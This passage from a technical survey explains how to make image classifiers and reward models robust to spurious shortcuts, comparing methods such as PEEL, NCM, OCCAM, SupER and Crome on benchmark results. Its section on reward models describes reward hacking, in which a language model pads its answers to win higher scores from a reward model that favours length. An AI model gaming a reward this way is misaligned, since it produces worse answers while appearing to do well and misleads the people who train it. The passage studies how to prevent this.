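Attribute labels are worth collecting when a few named attributes cause many of the errors and their relation to the class is likely to change after deployment. To check whether an attribute causes errors, a developer can label a small sample and compare the model's accuracy on examples where the attribute agrees with the class and examples where it disagrees. If the two accuracies are similar, labelling the rest of the data will probably achieve little.

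Measuring accuracy on a rare group also requires enough examples of it. For a true accuracy of 80%, 64 examples give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Finding 64 members of a group that makes up 1% of the data takes about 6,400 randomly chosen examples. The rarest combinations in UrbanCars make up 0.25% of the data for both classes together, so finding 64 of them takes about 25,600. Labels already available in file headers or reports are therefore much more attractive than labels that need a person to look at every image.

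A limited labelling budget should go first to the validation set, then to a small held-out set for retraining the last layer. GroupDRO needs labels for the whole training set, so it makes sense when those labels are cheap or when the last layer no longer contains the core features. It also helps to label one or two attributes for validation only and leave them out of the correction. If accuracy falls where one of these attributes is uncommon, the correction has probably moved the model from one shortcut to another.

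Labelling individual cues is not worth the effort when the shortcut consists of many weak ones, such as the 784 faint pixels in the MNIST example. Domain labels can cover such cues together, so a developer could run GroupDRO on groups defined by hospital and diagnosis. A new hospital whose images resemble none of these groups would still lie outside GroupDRO's ambiguity set.

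## Using synthetic edits of suspected features

Methods that use attribute labels can only reweight existing examples. If every water bird in the training set is on water, reweighting cannot show the model a water bird in a forest. An edit can do this by replacing the background and keeping the label. Edits do not require attribute labels, but someone has to propose the right edits, and an edit that accidentally changes the correct answer trains the model on a wrong label. Ali Alavi analyses both problems in *Peel, Don't Whack*, first in a linear model and then in deep networks.

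### From a suspected feature to a retrained model

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), starts from an ordinarily trained model and works as follows:

1. List candidate edits, such as replacing the background, removing a watermark or shifting the colours.
2. Apply each edit to held-out examples. A validator, usually another model, checks whether the label still holds and rejects the edits that changed it.
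3. Measure how far each edit moves the current model's output, using the average absolute change in the logit margin (the score for one class minus the score for the other). Keep the edits that move it significantly more than null edits do. A null edit is a change known to be irrelevant, such as a slight crop.
4. Audit 50 accepted examples of each remaining edit. Drop the edit if the upper confidence limit on its share of wrong labels exceeds 15%. With no errors in 50, the limit is 5.8%.
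5. Retrain the model on edited copies and return to step 2. Stop when no candidate moves the output more than the null edits.

For an input x with label y, let T(x) be a randomly edited copy and p the model's predicted probabilities. Retraining minimises

ℓ(f(T(x)), y) + μ KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|T(x))).

The first term rewards the right answer on the copy. The second, the consistency term, is zero when the model gives the original and the copy the same probabilities, and grows as those probabilities diverge. Alavi sets the consistency term's weight, μ, to 1.

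T randomises all the selected features at once, and Alavi applies it to every training example. If half of the examples stay unedited, any shortcut among those features still predicts the label in that half. In an experiment with four planted shortcuts, editing only half of the examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 70.9% to 40.3%.

Null edits should be about as drastic as the real ones. A placebo edit leaves the suspected feature unchanged, for example by replacing one water scene with another. When Alavi used slight changes in brightness and blur as the null edits, 10 of 30 placebos also passed the test. With placebos as the null edits, no further placebo passed.

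### The sum that decides each group

In the linear model, two classes are equally common. The core feature agrees with the label with probability p, each shortcut agrees with its own probability, and the features are independent within each class. The *salience* of a feature is the log-odds that it agrees with the label:

s = log(p / (1 − p)).

By Bayes' rule, a feature that points to a class multiplies the odds of that class by p/(1 − p), and a feature that points away divides them by the same factor. In logarithms, the saliences add and subtract. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these log-odds. An edit that randomises a feature makes it agree with the label half the time, so its salience becomes log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and it drops out of the sum. For examples whose core feature points the right way,

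margin = s_core + Σ s_j (unedited shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s_j (unedited shortcuts that disagree).

The model classifies a group correctly if and only if its margin is positive.

Suppose a shadow on the lung gives the right diagnosis in 85% of scans, a hospital marker in 90% and the image contrast in 80%. The saliences are 1.735 for the shadow, 2.197 for the marker and 1.386 for the contrast. The table gives the margin of each group under each choice of edits.

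| Edits randomise | Neither misleads | Marker misleads | Contrast misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.318 | 0.924 | 2.546 | −1.848 |
| Contrast only | 3.932 | −0.462 | 3.932 | −0.462 |
| Marker only | 3.121 | 3.121 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Both | 1.735 | 1.735 | 1.735 | 1.735 |

Randomising only the contrast makes the model misclassify the group with a misleading marker, which it had classified correctly. The contrast and the shadow together had outweighed the marker, and the edit removed the contrast's contribution. This gives a mechanism for the Whac-A-Mole effect that Li and colleagues observed. In general, randomising a shortcut that agrees with the label lowers a group's margin by that shortcut's salience. The group goes from correctly classified to misclassified exactly when its margin was positive but no larger than that salience.

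The worst case still improves with every shortcut covered. The lowest margin is the core feature's salience minus the saliences of all unedited shortcuts, and here it rises from −1.848 to −0.462, although the model still gets that group wrong. Randomising only the marker makes every group correct, because the shadow's salience of 1.735 exceeds the contrast's 1.386. It is therefore enough for a developer to cover shortcuts in order of decreasing salience until the remaining saliences add up to less than the core feature's.

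The edits make the model more robust but less accurate at the training hospitals. Without edits, the model predicts from the majority of the three features and is right on 94.1% of scans. When the edits randomise the marker, it uses the shadow alone and is right on 85%.

The same sum shows why many faint cues are hard to remove one at a time. A pixel that agrees with the label 55% of the time has a salience of only 0.2, but 784 such pixels, if independent, total 157. A core feature that is right 99.9% of the time has a salience of 6.9. It can outweigh at most 34 of these pixels, so edits would have to cover the other 750.

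### Edits that change the right answer

Suppose an image generator, told to remove the hospital marker, also erases the shadow, and the validator accepts the result. The copy keeps its pneumonia label, so it teaches the model that a clear lung means pneumonia. If a share δ of accepted edits reverse the core feature in this way, that feature agrees with the label with probability p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. Let R be the total salience of the unedited shortcuts and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). Every group stays correct as long as

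δ < δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

If the edits randomise only the marker, R is 1.386 and σ(R) is 0.8, so the tolerance is 0.05/0.7, or about 7%. If they randomise both shortcuts, R is 0 and the tolerance is 50%. Partial coverage therefore needs a much better validator.

Uneven classes reduce the tolerance further. If only 20% of scans show pneumonia, the model starts with log-odds of 1.386 against pneumonia, which has the same effect on pneumonia scans as one more misleading shortcut. With both shortcuts covered, the tolerance falls from 50% to 7%. With only the marker covered, the model misclassifies pneumonia scans that have misleading contrast, even if the validator is perfect.

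A single bad edit can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy when the training data contain no noise and the model fits every example. For example, an edit might erase the shadow from a pneumonia scan but leave the contrast typical of pneumonia, while the scan keeps its pneumonia label. A model that uses only shadow and contrast cannot distinguish this scan from a healthy one with the same contrast, so if it fits the edited scan, it must misclassify the healthy one. In Alavi's simulation, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A sufficiently strong penalty on large weights prevented this.

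### Planted shortcuts in deep networks

To test the theory on networks, Alavi added four shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The expected number of training images in which none of the four matches the label is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so this group, the hardest, is probably empty.

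Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on new images with the same correlations, but 0.0% in the worst group. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that this network can reach from the animals alone. Averaged over the possible choices of which shortcuts to cover, it was only 0.1% with one covered, 0.7% with two and 6.3% with three. This fits the rule, because each shortcut was stronger than the core feature.

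Alavi tested all 512 combinations of already covered shortcuts, newly covered shortcut and group. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and another, unedited shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

PEEL found all four shortcuts in each of five runs and reached 71.3%, compared with 60.8% without the audit. GroupDRO scored 34.4% and DFR 43.6%, even though both used group labels. Retraining only the last layer on edited images gave 19.0%, because the network, trained from scratch, had hardly learned to represent the animals.

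The second experiment added four more shortcuts but covered only the original four. On the 15 groups where only the uncovered shortcuts were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of these groups and improved in none, so robustness to the covered shortcuts did not carry over to the others.

Redundant shortcuts are also hard to detect. When there are eight, changing one rarely alters the prediction because the others outweigh it. A test that counted changed predictions detected none of them in three of five runs. PEEL's test of the logit margin detected all eight in all five runs and led to a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%.

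Alavi then pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a watermark as a second shortcut. The network was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Edits randomise | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark only | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

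Each edit on its own made the network more vulnerable to the other shortcut, while the worst case improved. Retraining only the last layer now worked well, reaching 95.7%, because the pretrained network already represented the birds.

The networks departed from the linear theory in several ways. The theory predicts that covering another shortcut with edits will not change accuracy for groups whose misleading shortcuts are already covered. In the experiment with cats and dogs, these groups lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut was covered, because the networks had been relying on it to correctly classify animals that are hard to recognise. The theory also predicts a sudden failure at δ*, but label-changing edits reduced accuracy gradually. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% when 30% of the edits changed the label.

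On the bird images, the theory initially overestimated the tolerable share of bad edits. Alavi predicted 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but 5% bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Accounting for water birds being only 21% of the birds lowers the predictions to 3% and 21%. These match the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure. The consistency term made bad edits more harmful. With both shortcuts covered and 10% bad edits, accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

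The average saliences measured on the bird images also predicted that no group as a whole would change from right to wrong. The losses came from individual birds that were hard to classify. The additive rule is therefore a good guide to which groups will gain or lose, but not to how much.

### Exact and generated edits on standard benchmarks

These experiments used a list of candidate edits that someone had written in advance. MD-PEEL, the mistake-driven version, instead builds the list from the model's errors. For each class, it compares held-out images that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong with the training images that the model classifies most confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context, excluding properties of the object itself. Each hypothesis becomes a pair of edits, one adding the suspected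 feature and one removing it, and PEEL tests them as before.

This identified the background on Waterbirds, the background and the accompanying object on UrbanCars, and sex on CelebA. Alavi then made the edits in two ways. For the exact edits, a language model matched each hypothesis to one of the benchmark's own operations, such as pasting the same bird onto another scene. This is possible only where researchers built the images from separate layers, and it tests only whether the method can choose an edit from a short list, not whether it can invent one. For the generated edits, an image generator repainted part of the photograph.

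The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a set of synthetic dog pictures in which the background predicts the breed.

| Benchmark | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
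| CelebA | 44.8% | Not available | 42.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | Not available | 73.2% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | Not available | 46.5% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

Exact edits beat both group-label methods on every benchmark where exact edits were available. The margin on Waterbirds is small, however, and Alavi did not tune the competing methods. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 91.4% on Waterbirds with a tuned GroupDRO. Generated edits improved on ERM on five of the six benchmarks but beat both group-label methods on only one. ShortcutProbe, which uses neither edits nor group labels, also beat generated edits on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%).

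The generated edits rarely damaged the object, because the generator repainted only the area outside a mask around it. An editor that redrew the whole picture altered the object in 75–81% of edits, and the validator accepted many of those edits. The main weakness of the masked edits was that they often failed to change the suspected feature. On the three benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of accepted edits changed the true background type, for example from water to land. This range somewhat understates their success, because some edits, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to change the background type. None of the three editors in the trial could reliably add or remove the watermark.

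In CelebA, the spurious feature is a person's sex, which is not a separate part of the picture, so an edit that changes it can easily change the hair colour too, and with it the correct label. In the first of three runs, the hypothesis about men passed the statistical test, but the audit removed it because 11 of the 33 audited edits had changed the hair colour or the person. The run kept edits to beards and to a sports-stadium background, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. In the other two runs no edit passed the audit, and the procedure returned the original model.

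Better editors may help. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an editor that changes one concept at a time. On a version of the CelebA hair task, this editor scored 35.5 and a rival scored 23.4 on a measure of how much the edits improve a classifier trained on them.

Alavi also tried to avoid using a list by training a network to generate edits that changed the classifier's predictions, but the network learned to paint over the object. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the validator accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal, and it accepted 92% of those that had altered the bird. Even with a perfect validator, the network found almost no useful edits, so the validator's errors were not the only problem.

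### What the certificate guarantees

PEEL also produces a certificate, an upper limit on the final model's error that holds for any architecture. Let err be the error on fresh labelled examples, Γ_t the share of accepted edits of type t that change the prediction, and δ̄_t the upper limit on wrong labels from a new audit. With a chosen level of confidence,

error ≤ err + ε + max_t (Γ_t + ε_t) / (1 − δ̄_t),

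where ε and ε_t allow for sampling error and shrink with the square root of the sample size. For one model trained on the birds with watermarks, the largest term came from the background edit, and the limit was 1.4% + 2.7% + (1.2% + 2.9%)/(1 − 0.091) ≈ 8.6%. The measured error on images with that edit was 1.6%.

The guarantee applies to any mixture of the original data and data with one valid edit per example. It does not cover shortcuts for which nobody proposed an edit, or combinations of edits. In a simulation, adding the separate terms for two edits would have suggested an error of 52%, but the model was wrong every time both edits applied.

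The guarantee also does not cover groups in which a shortcut always misleads, because a randomised shortcut still agrees with the label half the time. Alavi computed the same limit for the ordinarily trained bird models, and it never exceeded 14.9%, but those models were wrong on about a third of the images in which both shortcuts misled.

The certificate also assumes that the validator does not favour some examples over others. In a simulation where it rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the model's prediction, the true error exceeded the limit in 98% of trials. Developers must also use examples and an audit that were not involved in choosing the edits or training the model.

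### Randomising a whole region

Replacing a background changes every cue in it, including those that nobody has named. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use this approach in three stages:

1. One network finds the object and another outlines it. An image generator then repaints everything else four times, following fixed prompts such as a misty lake or a forest floor.
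2. The classifier's feature extractor learns to give the same object similar representations on different backgrounds, and different objects dissimilar ones.
3. The classifier trains for two epochs with balanced groups and four with GroupDRO.

Tests of the method used Waterbirds and subsets of MetaShift and NICO++. In the MetaShift subset, the training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test images show both animals on shelves. In the NICO++ subset, the task is to tell foxes from wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, neither of which appeared in the training images or the prompts.

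| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR | Generative randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 91.6% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.7% |
| NICO++ | 74.9% | 76.1% | 87.3% | 87.4% |

The method clearly outperforms DFR only on MetaShift. Without the second stage, its accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, slightly below GroupDRO on the original images, so the repainted images alone do not account for the Waterbirds result. The method still needs group labels, and its Waterbirds prompts specify water and land. The developer does not have to list cues within the background, but someone has to identify the background as the problem.

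*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) does not use group labels. For Waterbirds, people marked the patches containing the bird in 287 images. A network trained on these patches separated birds from backgrounds in the remaining images, and a second network filled the holes left by the birds. The researchers then pasted each bird onto random backgrounds, drawn equally from images of both classes. This roughly balances water and land when class and background usually go together.

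The method is most useful when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. Roder and Schweighofer removed all water birds on land and land birds on water from the training set. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% for ERM, 27.6% for GroupDRO and 15.1% for DFR, while background swapping reached about 92%. The filling did not need to be realistic; scrambled pixels often worked well.

A language model can rewrite a sentence in many ways without changing its meaning. For the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, Alavi used 12 kinds of rewriting, such as changing names, adding negations or altering the style. Training on all 12 equally gave 64.7% on HANS, where word-overlap shortcuts fail, compared with 62.8% for edits chosen by MD-PEEL and 59.0% for ordinary training. MD-PEEL's hypotheses never included word overlap, so its selection had no advantage over using all 12. Identifying the right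 feature still helped, as a method designed around the known overlap shortcut reached 69.8%.

Broad randomisation can also remove useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), divide the features that vary between domains into spurious ones and robust ones, which help to predict the label in every domain. In wildlife camera photographs, the look of a particular site is spurious, but the habitat is a fair clue to the species. Swapping backgrounds at random removes both. Their targeted augmentation pastes an animal only into scenes from places where its species occurs. For tissue images, they vary the stain colours across the whole image, which doesn't require a list of how each laboratory's images differ.

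Chest X-rays are a harder case than birds. Compton and colleagues found the hospital's signature even in the centre of the scan, so replacing everything outside the lungs would not remove it. Under the additive rule, the signature might then affect the model's predictions more visibly, because fewer other cues would remain to outweigh it. Randomly changing the contrast and sharpness of the whole scan could disrupt part of the signature, but strong changes could also hide a faint shadow that is the only sign of pneumonia.

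## Specifying what should matter instead of what should not

Core features are often few enough to specify even when the spurious ones are not. A radiologist could describe what pneumonia looks like in a few sentences, but could not list every trace that a hospital leaves on its scans. A developer can specify core features with pairs of inputs that deserve the same answer, an outline of the object, the name of a broader category, or a written list of qualities. A wrong description of the core features can leave a shortcut in place, as a gap in a list of spurious features does, but it can also discard useful signal.

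### Pairs that deserve the same answer

Suppose a patient has two X-rays on the same day, on different machines. The diagnosis does not depend on the machine, so a classifier should ignore whatever the machine changed. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) call two inputs an *invariant pair* if the classifier with the smallest loss in its worst domain would give both the same prediction. We can pair the two scans without naming what differs between them, as long as we know that only spurious features changed.

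Their method, noisy counterfactual matching (NCM), starts from ERM with a constraint:

minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y)] subject to f(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ′) for every pair j.

For a linear classifier with weights θ, the constraint becomes θ · (xⱼ − xⱼ′) = 0. Suppose two numbers summarise each scan, and both depend on the shadow on the lung and on how the machine affects the image. One patient's scans are (2, 1) and (3, 3), which differ by (1, 2). The constraint is then θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0, so the score must be a multiple of 2x₁ − x₂, which equals 3 for both scans. This single pair removes the machine's influence, and the labelled data are needed only to set the sign, scale and threshold.

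Real pairs are noisy, because the patient may breathe or stand differently the second time. With enough noisy pairs, the differences point in every direction, and an exact constraint would leave the classifier nothing to use. NCM therefore keeps only the main directions:

1. Subtract the two members of each pair and collect the differences in a matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the r directions along which the differences are largest.
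3. Remove those directions from every input and train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

For logistic regression, Bai and colleagues prove that in a new domain

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ √(λ₁D² + λₛ₊₁).

The values λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how far the new domain moves inputs along each spurious direction. Here s is the smaller of r and the number of spurious dimensions, and D is the distance between the estimated and the true main directions. When r = 0, the method is ordinary training, and the extra term grows with √λ₁ as the shift gets stronger. When the pairs are perfect and cover every spurious direction, the extra term is zero.

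Covering every spurious dimension takes at least one pair per dimension. A problem with 1,000 such dimensions would need 1,000 pairs, whereas IRM would need 1,001 domains. The pairs could all come from two machines, as long as the machines alter different patients' scans in different ways. A third machine that changes images in some new direction would still cause errors. The proof also assumes linear relations and a shift that does not affect the causes of the label.

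In a simulation with 20 spurious dimensions, 20 perfect pairs were enough to match a classifier trained on the test domain. Bai and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on frozen CLIP features. On the coloured digits, NCM reached 69.3% test accuracy, compared with 9.3% for ordinary training and a ceiling of 75%. LISA, which blends training examples, did equally well. On a version of Waterbirds with 240 pairs, NCM raised worst-group accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%.

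Pathologists can easily obtain pairs by rescanning the same slide, as Filiot and colleagues did with five scanners. A second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so hospitals would probably collect only a few pairs.

### Cutting out the object

When the label refers to one object in a picture, its outline can serve as the description. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, use outlines without any further training. Their procedure is called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks):

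1. A segmentation model divides the picture into masks for the separate objects and the background. It does not need to know what the objects are.
2. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture to the mask and enlarges the result.
3. CLIP classifies each cut-out.
4. A selection rule picks the cut-out that probably shows the labelled object, and CLIP's answer for it becomes the final answer.

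The best published scores depend on selecting the cut-out for which CLIP gives the true label the highest probability. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires the true label, but Rubinstein and colleagues include it to test the quality of the cut-outs. Their usable rule relies on the average uncertainty of five CLIP models' predictions for each cut-out.

| | Whole picture | Usable rule | Rule with the true label |
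|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, swapped backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The usable rule improved results on three benchmarks and worsened them on ImageNet-9. The two rules distinguished objects from backgrounds almost equally well in ordinary ImageNet photographs, with AUCs of 0.896 and 0.901, so part of the gap in the table may arise because the true-label rule gives CLIP several chances per picture to be right.

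### CounterAnimals and a doubtful diagnosis

Cutting out the object can also test whether the background is causing a model's errors. CounterAnimals is a test set of photographs from 45 ImageNet animal classes. Its common half shows typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and its counter half shows less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP models score lower on the counter half, and the usual explanation is that they rely on the background. If so, removing the background should close the gap.

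The gap for the CLIP model in the table above shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5 with the true-label rule and to 8.8 with the usable one. AlphaCLIP's gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP takes the mask as an extra image channel and still receives the background. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the counter photographs may simply be harder. The 6.5-point reduction for CLIP may overstate the role of the background, since cropping also enlarges the animal.

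In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examine CLIP's errors. They group the patches of an image by their CLIP features, block CLIP's attention to one group at a time, and measure how much the match between the image and the class name weakens. They then compare the influential regions with outlines of the animal and the background. They count an error as background-driven if CLIP's wrong answer depends mainly on the background.

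A smaller CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the common half and 46.6% of the counter half. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the common half and 7.26% in the counter half, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each half, so it accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In 60.4% of the errors across both halves, the model confused similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs. Differences in pose, viewpoint and size also contribute.

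The two estimates of the background's share of the gap are far apart, at 6.5 of 15 points and 1.4 of 14.5. The studies used different CLIP models and measured different things. A background can change a close decision between jaguar and cheetah even when most of the evidence comes from the animal, and Agarwal and colleagues would count that as a foreground error. But neither study supports blaming the background for the whole gap.

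Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to separate the causes. It places objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background, then varies their size, viewpoint and position. New backgrounds alone lowered the smaller CLIP model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost zero for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of the drop may have occurred because the image editor also altered the objects.

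Across 18 CLIP-type models, shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint caused the largest further drops in accuracy. One large model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 32.6% when the object shrank and to 30.3% when the viewpoint changed. The share of its errors caused by the background rose from 15.7% to 30.2% for small objects, but only to 17.1% for new viewpoints. Removing the background might help with small objects but would do little for unfamiliar viewpoints, which require more varied training pictures.

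### Naming a broader category

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the core features with a single word, the name of a *superclass*. A superclass is the category above the task's own classes, such as "bird" for water birds and land birds. If every water bird in the training set is on water and every land bird is on land, a dataset for classifying birds contains the same pictures with the same labels as a dataset for classifying backgrounds. The word "bird" distinguishes the two tasks.

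Their method, SupER, uses the word as follows:

1. A network compresses each image into 512 numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. A penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently. Half of them are reserved for relevant features and half for irrelevant ones.
2. CLIP receives the prompt "a bird" and produces a heat map of the matching regions. Reversing the map marks everything else.
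3. Two classifiers learn the task's labels, one from each half of the numbers. Another penalty pulls the relevant classifier's heat map towards CLIP's map and the irrelevant classifier's towards the reversed map.
4. A penalty on large weights encourages the relevant classifier to spread its reliance over many features.
5. After training, the developer discards the irrelevant classifier.

The prompt is the same for every image, so it doesn't bias CLIP towards any class. This is useful because CLIP also relies on shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues used CLIP to classify the birds directly, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 41.6%.

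A linear model motivates the last two steps. Two sets of features have correlation ρ in training and none at test time. If the developer knows which set is core, adding the other only makes the estimates noisier. With equal variances, this multiplies the excess error by 2/(1 − ρ²), or about 21 at ρ = 0.95. If either set might be core, using both is safer once there are enough data, because a wrong guess causes an error that more data cannot remove. SupER therefore relies on several features within the superclass instead of trying to identify the core one.

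The table gives worst-group accuracy. CnC is a rival that, like SupER, trains without group labels.

| | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR | CnC | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 64.9% | 87.2% | 89.7% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| Waterbirds, two groups absent from training | 46.4% | 56.5% | 48.2% | 62.1% | 79.7% |
| Spawrious, hard many-to-many | 50.7% | 49.9% | 54.1% | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| SpuCo Dogs (small and big dogs) | 54.5% | 83.8% | 71.3% | 65.6% | 69.7% |

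SupER is most useful when the training set lacks some of the groups in the test set. On Waterbirds with two groups absent, it came close to the 83.0% that ordinary training reached on images of the bird alone. In the hardest MetaShift test, where the training dogs appeared with boats and surfboards, SupER scored 71.4% and the next-best method scored 59.5%. When the training set contains examples of every group, methods that use group labels do better.

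Liu and colleagues report a lead of 25.8 points on the Spawrious task, but the lead shrinks to 1.2 points when CnC is included. To match earlier work, they also stopped training when worst-group accuracy peaked on validation sets that included the groups absent from training. A developer with no examples of those groups would need a different stopping rule and might get a worse model.

### Rubrics for reward models

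A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. If the answers labelled better tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model can then raise its score by padding, a form of *reward hacking*. Formatting, tone and many stylistic features that nobody has listed can cause the same problem.

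Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the qualities that make an answer good are far fewer than the spurious ones. Their method, Crome, builds new training pairs from a description of those qualities:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should matter, such as factuality and relevance. These are the causal rubrics.
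2. It rewrites a weaker answer to improve one quality, or a better answer to damage one. The label favours the upgraded version over the original, and the original over the degraded version.
3. To make a *neutral pair*, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

Let Δ be the first answer's score minus the second's, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The loss is −log σ(Δ) when the first answer should score higher and −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] for a tie. The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

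Neutral pairs are included because an upgraded answer often changes in more than one way. A clearer explanation may also be longer, so the upgraded pairs alone could teach the reward model to prefer length. A neutral pair attaches both answers to an unrelated question, where neither is useful but one is still longer. Labelling the pair a tie trains the reward model to score the two equally despite the difference in length. However, the model could still learn to reward length only when an answer is relevant.

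Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised model, that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. Going from 100 to 10,000 attributes would roughly double the number of examples needed to keep that part of the error constant. The proof assumes that changing a core quality leaves the spurious ones unchanged, so it does not cover cases where making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

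Crome was tested on RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. RRM, a competing method, also adds comparisons designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. The figures are for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly.

| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
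| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome's average beat RRM's by 1.1 to 5.5 points in all six comparisons, which covered three base models and two kinds of reward model. The gains came mainly from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on chat in five of the six comparisons and on hard chat in three.

reWordBench tests whether a reward model keeps its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning does not. With the same Gemma model, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench in relative terms, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM. Much of its lead on reworded inputs was therefore already present on the original ones.

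The more answers a reward model chooses from, the more likely they are to include rare spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with a language model, used Crome and RRM to select one each, and compared the selections using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better for 45.5% of prompts and RRM's for 22.0%, and rated the rest as ties. The ratio was also about two to one with four answers per prompt, so Crome's advantage held with the larger set. However, GPT-4's judgments may also depend on spurious features.

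### When the description is wrong

Badly matched pairs can be worse than no pairs. PACS, a set of pictures of objects in four visual styles, has no true pairs. When Bai and colleagues matched its pictures at random, NCM's accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training, because random pairs also differ in their core features. Matching each picture with its nearest neighbour raised accuracy to 95.3% on PACS but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.1% to 52.1%. If r, the number of directions removed, is too small, spurious directions remain, and if it is too large, core ones are removed too.

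SupER tolerated moderate errors in its prompt. Replacing "dog" with the vaguer "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy on Spawrious by 4.8 points on average. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues replaced "bird" with the too-narrow "waterfowl" and "songbird" and saw only a small drop, probably because CLIP's heat maps for these words look much like the one for "bird". Using several prompts at once usually hurt performance. Following CLIP's map too strictly also hurt, because it left the network less freedom to learn what distinguishes the classes.

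Even an accurate outline or category lets through any spurious feature inside it, such as the hospital signature in the centre of chest X-rays. Invariant pairs suit the X-rays better because they can reveal a machine's effect anywhere in the image.

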